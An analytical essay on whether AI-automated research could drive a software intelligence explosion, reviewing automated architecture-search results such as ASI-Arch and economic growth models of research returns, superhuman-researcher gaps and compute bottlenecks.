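A search can also find designs that score well on its test but are less useful on other tasks. In *Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026), AlphaEvolve searched for better activation functions, the simple functions that networks apply to their internal numbers. It started from the most common one, rediscovered another standard one, and then combined familiar pieces in new ways. These combinations gave the best balance between a high score and usefulness on other tasks. Later the search produced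 very elaborate functions that used information from the whole batch of data.

### ASI-Arch and its critics

A standard transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention avoids this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, which loses some detail. In 2025 a Chinese team released ASI-Arch, a system that uses language models to propose linear attention designs, write the code, train the networks and analyze the results. In the first version of their paper, the team called this an "AlphaGo moment" and claimed to have found a scaling law for scientific discovery.

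*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a search system that ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. The team then tested about 150 designs at 340 million parameters and five at 1.3 billion, using about 20,000 GPU-hours in all. Averaged over 14 tests, the best large model scored 52.01%, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet, the human-designed architecture the search started from.

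Critics suspected that the winners were just lucky, which is a serious concern when a search tries so many designs. If 1,773 designs were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best would still score about 3.4 standard deviations above average. Retesting at larger sizes removes most of this effect. But the best design's advantage was 1.52 points on the eight tests that had guided the search, and only 0.25 on six new ones. Differences of half a point may mean little, since Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement of DeltaNet by human researchers, scored 0.58 points below the original in the same comparison.

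The claimed scaling law is that the number of successful designs rose steadily with the number of experiments. But about three quarters of all the designs tried at the smallest size beat DeltaNet and passed the first filters, and a rising count of designs that pass a fixed standard doesn't establish that the best one keeps getting much better.

The five finalists also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. With equal computing time, DeltaNet could have trained on more text and made up some of the difference. The main comparison doesn't include a standard transformer.

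Xu and colleagues asked a language model where the ideas in each design came from. It classified only 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 best designs as original, and traced the rest to published research or to the system's earlier experiments. But applying the lessons to other families of linear models produced gains of 0.14, 0.35 and 2.05 points.

### The searches of 2026

More recent work has dealt with some of these criticisms. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) used 16 agents running GPT-6 Astra. Each agent had a background in a different field, such as signal filtering or dynamical systems, and kept notes on its own experiments. The system gave more turns to agents whose ideas had recently worked, while still trying the others. It trained 63 candidate architectures, each with 150 million parameters. Every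 candidate used the same total compute, so designs that needed more computation per token were trained on less text.

The best design keeps two kinds of memory. One agent had changed the order in which the memories learn from a mistake, which improved text prediction but weakened reasoning and recall. Another agent saw this result and reversed the order, which produced the best design. Three versions of the experiment, each without one feature of the agent team, found weaker designs, but each version ran only once.

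At 1.3 billion parameters, the new design still beat Gated DeltaNet-2, the human-designed architecture it started from, in every category, but most of the gains had shrunk. Its perplexity on one body of text was 1.9% lower, compared with 3.1% lower at the small size. Its lead in finding facts hidden in a long text fell from 4 percentage points to 0.4, though on common-sense questions it went from slightly behind to almost 2 points ahead.

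The search took little compute. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, training the 63 candidates took about 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, hardly more than a single training run at the larger size. This excludes the compute used to run the agents. Grok 4's training took about 600,000 times as much compute as that larger run, so the test was far below frontier scale.

Other groups have compared their designs with an ordinary transformer. *Composer* (Acun et al., 2026) searched at small scale for ways to combine transformer layers with other kinds. The resulting designs made better predictions than Meta's Llama 3.2 architecture at every size from 350 million to 8 billion parameters, and scored up to about 2% higher on practical tests. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin et al., 2026) used language-model agents for a similar search. It gave 11 agents 24 hours to test models with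 millions of parameters, then enlarged the best designs to as many as 3 billion. At 1 billion, two of these improved on Llama 3.2's accuracy by 2.4% and 3.8%, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*. All the models in that comparison trained on the same amount of text, which favours any design that does more computation per token.

| System | Size of models in search | Largest test | Gain | Did it last at larger scale? |
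|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Not applicable | Gemini's own training | 1% less training time | Yes, in use |
| ASI-Arch | 20 million | 1.3 billion | 0.97 points over DeltaNet | Partly; 0.25 points on new tests |
| Liu and colleagues | 150 million | 1.3 billion | 1.9% lower perplexity than Gated DeltaNet-2 | Yes, but most gains shrank |
| Composer | Small | 8 billion | Up to about 2% over Llama 3.2 | Yes |
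| Pepe and colleagues | Millions | 3 billion | 2.4% to 3.8% over Llama 3.2 (at 1 billion) | Yes, at 1 billion |

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends a loop like ASI-Arch's beyond architecture to the preparation of training data and to training algorithms, and reports gains in all three. In *Infinity Machine* (2026), an agent redesigned a model of at most 20 million parameters that had to train within half an hour on one chip. The new design closed 24% of the gap in text prediction between the starting model and GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. Both used very small models, where each trial takes little compute and years of work at the largest companies have left more room for improvement than in large models.

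### What a gain is worth in years

An efficiency gain means more when set against the pace at which software improves anyway:

years of ordinary progress = log(gain) / log(yearly growth in software efficiency)

| Gain in training efficiency | If software doubles in efficiency each year | If it triples |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 days | 3 days |
| 10% | 7 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 4-fold | 2 years | 1.3 years |
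| 10-fold | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 100-fold | 6.6 years | 4.2 years |

AlphaEvolve's 1% saving on Gemini's training was therefore worth less than a week. AlphaEvolve also saved engineers' time by replacing weeks of expert work with days of automated experiments.

Liu and colleagues measured the quality of their agents' design at a fixed compute budget, so converting its lead into an equivalent amount of training compute takes an extra step. The large Gated DeltaNet-2 took about 58 times as much compute to train as the small one, and its perplexity was 54% lower on one body of text and 80% lower on another. At that rate, the new design's lead at the large size is equivalent to between 4% and 11% more training compute, or about three to eight weeks of progress if software efficiency doubles each year. This rough estimate is probably a little low, because extra compute tends to improve predictions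 less as models grow. It also compares the design only with other linear attention designs, not with the best software at a leading company.

Gains this small could still matter if they kept coming and could all be combined. Closing a 2,000-fold gap would take about 80 gains of 10% each, but only five or six as large as the one Primer reported.

### Could a search find another transformer?

The best reason to expect a large improvement is that searches so far have used very little compute. A data centre with 300,000 H100s could supply ASI-Arch's 20,000 GPU-hours in four minutes. Repeating all 1,773 of its small experiments at a larger scale, with 1.3-billion-parameter models each trained on 15 billion tokens, would take about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 0.05% of the compute used to train Grok 4. A leading AI company could run many such searches without delaying its next model.

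The lack of original ideas in ASI-Arch's best designs is also weaker evidence against a jump than it seems, because the transformer itself was largely a new combination of known parts. Translation systems already used attention, its central operation, and the transformer's inventors removed the older components around it. A system that quickly recombines published ideas might find something comparable, especially if people no longer limit what it can try.

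But extra compute helps less and less when a search draws designs at random. If the quality of designs follows a bell curve, the best of 1,000 is about 3.2 standard deviations above average and the best of a million about 4.9, so a thousand times the compute puts the best design only about 50% further above average. Searches that build on their own results can avoid these diminishing returns. Liu and colleagues' agents found their best design in round 68 of 80, whereas agents without different backgrounds stopped improving after round 22.

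The compute needed for each trial is harder to avoid. If every candidate had to be trained with even a hundredth of Grok 4's compute, 1,773 of them would take about as much compute as training Grok 4 18 times. Searches therefore have to test designs in small models, but some of the most valuable changes may help only in large ones. Human researchers have also been trying to improve on the transformer since 2017, with far more compute than these projects used, and the leading models still use versions of it. Any large improvement that remains is probably either hard to think of or hard to recognise in a small test.

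Nobody has published an automated search that found an improvement as large as the transformer. The 2026 searches are stronger evidence that AI can keep finding modest gains than that it will soon find a huge one. But they don't rule out a huge one, because they covered few designs and tested them at small scale.

Even a tenfold improvement would leave much of the gap to a superhuman system. It would cut a 2,000-fold gap to 200-fold, and if effective compute grew twelvefold a year, the time needed to close it would fall from about 3.1 years to 2.1. To close the whole gap within a year, a company would need about a 170-fold efficiency gain on top of that growth. This could come from one extraordinary discovery, or from 54 separate 10% gains that all worked together in the largest models.

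## Could AI research speed itself up without any new hardware?

A company would find 54 separate improvements much sooner if each one helped it find the next. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, but ideas get harder to find, and the pace of progress depends on which effect is stronger.

### A model of automated research

The economist Charles Jones published an equation in 1995 that weighs the two effects against each other. He used it to describe productivity in whole economies, and others have since applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain. For AI software it reads

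d*A*/d*t* = δ*R*^λ*A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the level of software, *R* is the research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the percentage gain that a team of fixed size makes each year falls by about 30% every time the software doubles in efficiency.

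While people do the research, *R* grows only as fast as companies can hire. With fully automated research on fixed hardware, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers on the same chips. Putting *A* in place of *R* gives

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(λ−β)

Growth therefore accelerates only if λ is larger than β, which means that *r* = λ/β, the measure of returns to software research, exceeds one. Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so the pace is steady when *r* is exactly one.

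### Ten doublings

Ten doublings make software 1,024 times as efficient, one doubling short of closing a 2,000-fold gap. The table gives the total time for ten doublings if the first takes 12 months, and for ten and twenty doublings if the first takes one month. Every row uses λ = 0.6.

| β | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, first takes 12 months | Ten doublings, first takes 1 month | Twenty doublings, first takes 1 month |
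|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 200 months | 17 months | 64 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | Equal | 120 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 90 months | 7.5 months | 11 months |
| 0.2 | 3 | 24% shorter | 46 months | 3.9 months | 4.1 months |

An *r* of 1.2 is technically enough for an explosion, but a slow one. If the first doubling takes a year, the tenth still takes more than six months, compared with one month at an *r* of 3.

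How long the first doubling takes depends on how many AI workers the company can run. If it can run enough to cut that time from twelve months to one, all the totals shrink twelvefold. With λ at 0.6, a twelvefold speedup requires about 63 times the research effort, so a company with 1,000 human researchers would need the equivalent of 63,000. A system that costs $5,000 an hour to run, as in the earlier example, would supply the work of only about 3,800 researchers. Adding that to the work of the 1,000 people would make progress about 2.6 times as fast.

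Running cost therefore determines how fast progress starts, and *r* determines how that speed changes. For a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, the starting speed can easily matter more. A company whose first doubling takes one month finishes in ten months even if progress never accelerates, while one whose first doubling takes twelve months needs almost four years even with an *r* of 3. For larger improvements, *r* matters more. With an *r* of 3 and a first doubling of one month, the second ten doublings take about a week.

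The acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β, so their ratio, *r*, isn't enough to determine it. If λ were 0.3 and β 0.25, *r* would still be 1.2, but ten doublings would take 103 months instead of 90.

The equation also can't hold forever if *r* stays above one, because it implies infinitely good software at a finite date. Progress must slow before that date, which in the table's last row is about 50 months from the start if the first doubling takes a year.

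### Estimating *r* from past research

Nobody has yet observed fully automated AI research, so people estimate *r* from the work of human researchers. Software efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if research effort grows just fast enough to make up for the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. When both are growing steadily,

*r* = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

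For example, if the number of researchers doubles every 18 months and efficiency doubles every 12, *r* is 1.5.

Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method. They also fitted Jones's equation to data with statistical models that allow for random variation and sudden jumps. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, made one such jump in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. The resulting estimate for chess is 0.83, which would mean that research on chess programs could not sustain an explosion. The estimate is about 1.4 for image recognition and ranges from 1.1 to 3.5 for other kinds of software.

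*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compared how fast efficiency doubled in several fields with how fast research inputs grew, and estimated that *r* was between 1 and 4. Two later works used more specific evidence. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) started with the figure for image recognition and adjusted it by judgement. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill) estimated *r* directly for language models. Tadepalli compares all three with a new estimate based on the falling cost of running models.

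| Estimate | Evidence and method | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs; fitted growth equation | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several kinds of software; doubling times compared with growth in inputs | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Image recognition; adjusted by judgement | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Image recognition; growth equation | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
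| Ho and Whitfill | Language models; growth equation | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models; compared with growth in staff | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above one, but only the range for language models is entirely above one. The estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table, because several use the same image recognition data.

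The adjustments that Davidson and Houlden made are worth following, because the answer crosses the threshold or fails to depending on which of them one accepts:

1. They began with 1.4, the estimate for image recognition.
2. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also lets a company train a more capable model, which is worth more than extra copies of the old one.
3. They raised it to about 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools.
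4. They lowered it to 3, because experiment compute would stop growing.
5. They lowered it to 1.7, because some past ideas became available only when hardware grew. OpenAI had measured progress in image recognition in a way that partly removes this effect, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, not every nine.
6. They lowered it to 1.2, on the assumption that researchers would have used up many of the easier improvements by 2030.

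The second step matters most. Evidence from small machine-learning experiments suggested multiplying *r* by 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Without that step, the other adjustments bring *r* down to about 0.6. When they counted only the cost of running a model, they got a value between 1 and 2, but this left out the last three reductions, which would lower it to roughly 0.3 to 0.6. Their case for an *r* above one therefore depends heavily on how much a more capable researcher is worth compared with a larger number of ordinary ones.

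The fifth step may be too small. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues trained older kinds of model again, with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the results to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes that help more at larger scale multiplied efficiency by 2,700, and changes that help equally at any scale multiplied it by about 2.6. If future improvements follow the same pattern, fixed hardware would remove much of what has driven software progress. However, a company with today's chips already works at a large scale and could still discover ideas that help at that scale, so the 2.6-fold gain is better treated as a lower bound than as a forecast.

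Other evidence suggests that software is improving faster than these estimates imply. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training efficiency improves about threefold a year, and cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that techniques applied after training add another threefold improvement. Staff numbers grow about 2.4-fold a year, so a combined ninefold yearly gain would make *r* about 2.5. But Anthropic's figure is a rough guess, and techniques applied after training may soon run out of easy gains if the underlying model stays the same.

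### Who counts as a researcher?

Choosing the right measure of research effort is at least as hard as measuring efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year, a growth rate of 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies grow at 0.86 on the same scale, so *r* is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. But research and engineering staff numbers across the whole sector grow by only about 23% a year, or 0.21 on that scale, which gives an *r* of 4.4. If experiment compute also counts as research effort, effort grows at 1.15 and *r* falls to 0.8.

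It isn't obvious whether to count researchers narrowly or broadly. A leading company's own staff do much of the work on its models, but they also use ideas from universities and rivals. The problem is worse in new fields, where a small group of specialists can grow quickly while the wider profession barely grows.

Erdil and colleagues found that, for many technologies, no measure of research effort they tried made the equation fit the data significantly better than setting λ to zero, which would mean that extra effort has no effect. Since that is implausible, the result means that the historical data are too noisy, or the measures of effort too poor, to estimate how strongly progress responds to effort. The case for an explosion depends on the strength of that response.

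Economists also disagree about β. The usual evidence that ideas get harder to find is that the number of American researchers has risen while economic growth has stayed fairly flat. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025) studies 46 years of patents by American firms and finds that researchers have become more productive at patenting, with little sign of a general decline in high-quality patents. If ideas aren't getting harder to find, β is smaller than economists have assumed and *r* is larger. I give this little weight for AI, because the number of patents depends partly on patent law, and patents are a poor measure of improvements in training efficiency.

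Ho and Whitfill conclude that the existing data and assumptions are less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to improve them. For instance, a company could give several similar teams the same chips but different numbers of AI researchers, then compare how much each team improves a model. A few such trials might improve estimates of *r* more than another decade of data on staff numbers would.

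### How far could software improve?

If *r* is above one, the limits of software determine when the acceleration ends. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude short of those limits when AI first automates AI research.

Davidson and Houlden estimate that human learning is two to six orders of magnitude more efficient than AI training. A human brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years. If the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ FLOP to train, people learn about 10,000 times as efficiently, a gap of four orders of magnitude. The wider range allows for uncertainty.

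They then ask how much better than a person a learner could be:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Far more experience for each connection in the network | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of time spent on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the best of normal human variation | 3 to 10 times |
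| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The first row comes from comparing the brain with language models. A rule of thumb for training language models is to use about 20 tokens of data for each parameter. A brain has around 10¹⁴ connections but takes in perhaps one piece of data a second, or 10⁹ in 30 years. By this rule, the brain has far too little data for its size, though the rule may not apply to brains.

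Multiplying the low estimates gives about four orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because some of the gains may overlap, then added the gap between AI and human learning, which brought the range to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective training compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat this range as 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace.

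Several of these gains are little more than guesses, and the method multiplies them together. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, Davidson agreed that the uncertainty is much wider than the simulations assume, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range would also allow for limits much closer than six orders of magnitude away, which would make progress stall early.

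In the simulations, *r* falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero when software hits its limit. If *r* starts at 1.2, it falls to one a sixth of the way there, and progress stops accelerating. In the middle estimate, the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, so this happens after about two orders of magnitude. Progress stays fast for some time after that, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The simulations assume the steady fall in *r* for convenience, and *r* might instead stay high until software is close to its limit.

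It is also uncertain how much of this distance a takeoff needs to cover. Using a guess by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, Davidson and Houlden estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher would be about six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold, above the AI that first automates AI research. The evidence from Go and brain size suggested a gap of 30-fold to a few thousandfold. Davidson and Houlden's estimate starts from a slightly lower level, that of an average researcher at a leading company, but this explains only a small part of the difference. If the wider gap is right, the takeoff takes about twenty doublings instead of five to eleven, and the value of *r* matters much more.

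### How much progress could fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden start their simulations when AI can replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. In their growth equation, this 900-fold increase in research labour makes software progress only about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.8, and having them think 30 times as fast speeds it up by a further factor of 5.5. Faster thinking helps more because it doesn't lead to duplicated work.

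Other methods gave similar numbers. When five AI researchers were asked how much such a system would speed up progress, their answers implied a tenfold speed-up in software. When they estimated the separate sources of the speed-up, the total was 28-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a cautious range of 2- to 32-fold, with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found the easiest improvements.

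They count an improvement as a doubling of software if it is as useful as running twice as many copies. They think software has recently doubled about every three months by that measure. With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling would take about 11 days.

They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so achieving three years of overall progress through software alone would take six years' worth of software progress. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new approach to AI.

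The feedback loop changes these results surprisingly little. If the pace jumped at the start and then stayed constant, six years of software progress in one year would require a sixfold jump, and 60% of Davidson and Houlden's range for the starting speed-up is above six (on the logarithmic scale they use). Ten years of overall progress would require a 20-fold jump, and 17% of the range is above that. Their full simulations, with the feedback loop included, give 57% and 18%. The figures are close because, over a whole year, the runs that accelerate and the runs that slow down nearly cancel out.

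The feedback loop matters more for the fastest outcomes. Three years of progress fit into four months in 41% of the simulations, but would do so in only 21% of cases at a constant pace. Ten years fit into four months in 12% of the simulations, which would never happen at a constant pace. Someone who doubts that *r* is above one can therefore still expect several years of progress in the first year if automated researchers are numerous and fast enough, but not a decade of progress in a few months.

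Davidson and Houlden tested two changes to the model. In the first, a company uses part of each improvement to shorten its training runs, so that training doesn't hold up the faster research. This barely changed the results. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually for five years before full automation. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to about 30%, but this version also starts with a higher *r* and more room for improvement, so the increase doesn't show that a gradual start makes takeoff faster.

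### More researchers or more capable ones?

Jones's equation measures research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this is implausible for AI research. By this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, treats AI research as a large collection of tasks and separates two kinds of progress. *Efficiency* is how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already perform. *Capability* is the share of tasks that AI can perform at all. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

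If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply, but the company still has to wait for people to do the rest. With unlimited AI labour, the most research that can take place is

human research effort × (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(−1/(1−σ))

where σ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for missing work on another. At Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61, AI that can do half of all research tasks can raise research output at most about sixfold, however cheap it becomes. If it can do 90%, the limit is about 370-fold. If tasks can't replace one another at all, the limits are only twofold and tenfold.

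Suppose instead that only capability improves. The company can assign AI to more tasks, but its chips still run the same number of AI workers, so there are fewer of them per task. If the chips supply the work of 1,000 researchers and the company also employs 1,000 people, total effort can't exceed that of 2,000 researchers, even if AI learns to do almost everything. Since ideas keep getting harder to find, a workforce of fixed size makes slower and slower progress.

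Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*:

efficiency ratio = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

capability ratio = rate at which the share of tasks only people can do shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth rate of research effort)

In the model, an explosion occurs only if the ratios for efficiency and capability are both above one. Tadepalli's main estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability, so both conditions are met, though efficiency only narrowly. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling needed to keep progress from slowing.

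There is no complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with 50% probability. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute, which would stop growing if hardware were fixed. He estimates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

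### Why efficiency is the weak point

To see how much the conclusion depends on the inputs, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with values drawn at random from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. In 37%, only capability improved fast enough, in 7% only efficiency did, and in the remaining 7% neither did.

The 49% is not the probability of an explosion. Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, which come from noisy records of research done by people. Weighting some of those estimates more than others would give a different percentage from the same model. The calculation also doesn't allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

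Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80% of the simulations. Among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, none had an explosion, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. At the main estimate, slowing efficiency progress by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

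The estimate of 1.07 combines four measurements that differ widely. Half the weight goes to the 3.2-fold yearly fall in running costs that Gundlach and colleagues measured on science questions. The other half is split equally among three measurements, which are training efficiency for language models, training efficiency for image recognition, and the 2.6-fold gain over eleven years that didn't depend on scale. Used alone, the fall in running costs would give an efficiency ratio of 1.36, the language and image measurements 1.15 and 1.07, and the gain that didn't depend on scale only 0.10. The periods also differ, since the running costs cover April 2024 to November 2025 and the staff numbers start in late 2022.

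The capability ratio looks safer, but it relies on little evidence about long tasks. Tadepalli's estimate of how research time divides between long and short tasks comes from 15 of METR's tasks that took people more than four hours, none longer than 18.5 hours. Using all the tasks longer than one hour would cut the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 1.4. If, in addition, work on one task couldn't make up for work on another, the ratio would be about 0.5 and capability would become the bottleneck. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, with clear goals and automatic scoring, so AI may be slower to take over the real work.

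Tadepalli counts only the computing used to run AI researchers and leaves out what is needed for experiments and for training new models. AI also never quite automates every task in the model. If it did, the capability condition would no longer apply, leaving only the efficiency condition, which holds in 56% of the simulations.

The model also does not account for researchers better than any human. It treats an AI system with exceptional research taste only as a more efficient worker at choosing experiments, which assumes that enough ordinary choices are worth as much as one brilliant one. Tadepalli rejects this assumption for research as a whole, though it is less implausible for a single task. If superhuman taste could find improvements that no number of ordinary researchers would, an explosion could occur even if the efficiency ratio estimated from past data is below one.

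## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop the acceleration?

The simple equation behind *r* leaves out the chips that researchers need for their experiments. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips. Each researcher has 100 chips, so a trial that needs 1,000 chip-hours takes ten hours. If a million AI researchers share the same chips, each has a tenth of a chip and waits nearly 14 months for the same result. However the company schedules the trials, it can run only about 876,000 of them a year, fewer than one per researcher.

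### How far labour can replace chips

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace the single measure of research effort in Charles Jones's equation with a formula that has two inputs:

*F* = (γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here *F* is effective research effort, *K* is experiment compute, *L* is the combined labour of people and AI, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity σ measures how easily labour can replace experiment compute, whereas Tadepalli's σ measured how easily work on one research task can replace work on another. The table shows effective research effort as labour rises and experiment compute stays fixed, if both start at 1 and have equal weight.

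| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

The pace of progress rises less than effort does. With λ at 0.6, as in the earlier examples, 30 times the effort makes progress about 8 times as fast.

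If σ is above one, the condition for an explosion is still that *r* exceeds one. If σ is below one, effort can't rise past the ceiling, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu point out that growth could keep accelerating in this case only if ideas got *easier* to find as software improved. They consider this implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

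When σ is exactly one, there is no ceiling, but the acceleration continues only if *r* multiplied by labour's weight exceeds one. Ho and Whitfill put compute's weight at about two thirds, which leaves a third for labour, so *r* would have to be above three. Their estimate of *r* for language models is only 1.89.

Economists have measured σ between labour and capital in other industries. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Davidson, gives a range equivalent to about 0.45 to 0.87, which implies that unlimited labour could multiply output by at most roughly 2 to 100. For American manufacturing, σ is 0.7 and the limit is about fivefold.

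Davidson doubts that these figures apply to AI research. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also describe firms adding more workers of the same kind, but AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Estimates over longer periods are closer to one, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise to make use of plentiful labour. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

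Davidson discussed with AI researchers what unlimited labour could do, and finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. This puts σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range a shortage of chips matters little at first, because 100 times the labour yields 6 to 10 times the effort. A million times the labour yields 24 to 1,000 times the effort. The conclusion depends heavily on the judgement about the ceiling, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could hold that it is low.

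### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself, using figures from between 2014 and 2024 for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their method relies on prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace people with chips will increase its chips per employee far more than one that can't.

Over the decade, computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies greatly increased the amount they used per employee. In the baseline version of the model, these changes imply a σ of 2.58, which means that a company would use six times as much computing per employee if its price relative to wages halved. If so, labour could substitute for chips so well that a fixed stock of hardware would not be a great obstacle to the acceleration.

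The second version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest models. It replaces experiment compute with the number of such experiments the company can afford:

near-frontier experiments = *x* × research compute / training compute

The factor *x* accounts for learning from smaller trials. If researchers can extrapolate reliably from a trial a thousandth of full size, *x* is 1,000.

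Models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even as computing got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing. A buyer who spends relatively more on something as its price rises probably has no good substitute for it, and σ is estimated at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

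There is some evidence against the baseline. If it were correct, accounting for training compute should not change the estimate of σ, but it lowers the estimate from 2.58 to about zero. However, the lower estimate relies on worse data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use for experiments, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of their equation, which probably explains part of its very close fit.

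The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include sales and office staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently as a check, the baseline σ fell to 0.89. That is below one, but with equal weights the ceiling would be about 325, too high to matter early in a takeoff. The data can't determine which version is right, because the versions are based on different assumptions about what researchers need, and spending figures don't measure that.

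### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If a company's software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also train twice as many test models of a given ability. Both inputs in the formula double, so effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The condition for acceleration is again that *r* exceeds one. Davidson argues that this undermines the objection, which depends on one essential input staying fixed. His argument requires software for training test models to improve about as fast as software for running researchers.

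The reply fails if a useful trial has to be a certain fraction of the size of the company's largest model. Better software lets the company train a more capable model on the same chips, but a trial that needs 1% of the compute of the largest training run still needs 1%, so the number of trials doesn't change. Whitfill and Wu point out that a high but constant *x* doesn't help either. It raises the number of experiments once, but acceleration requires AI researchers to keep getting better at extrapolating from small trials.

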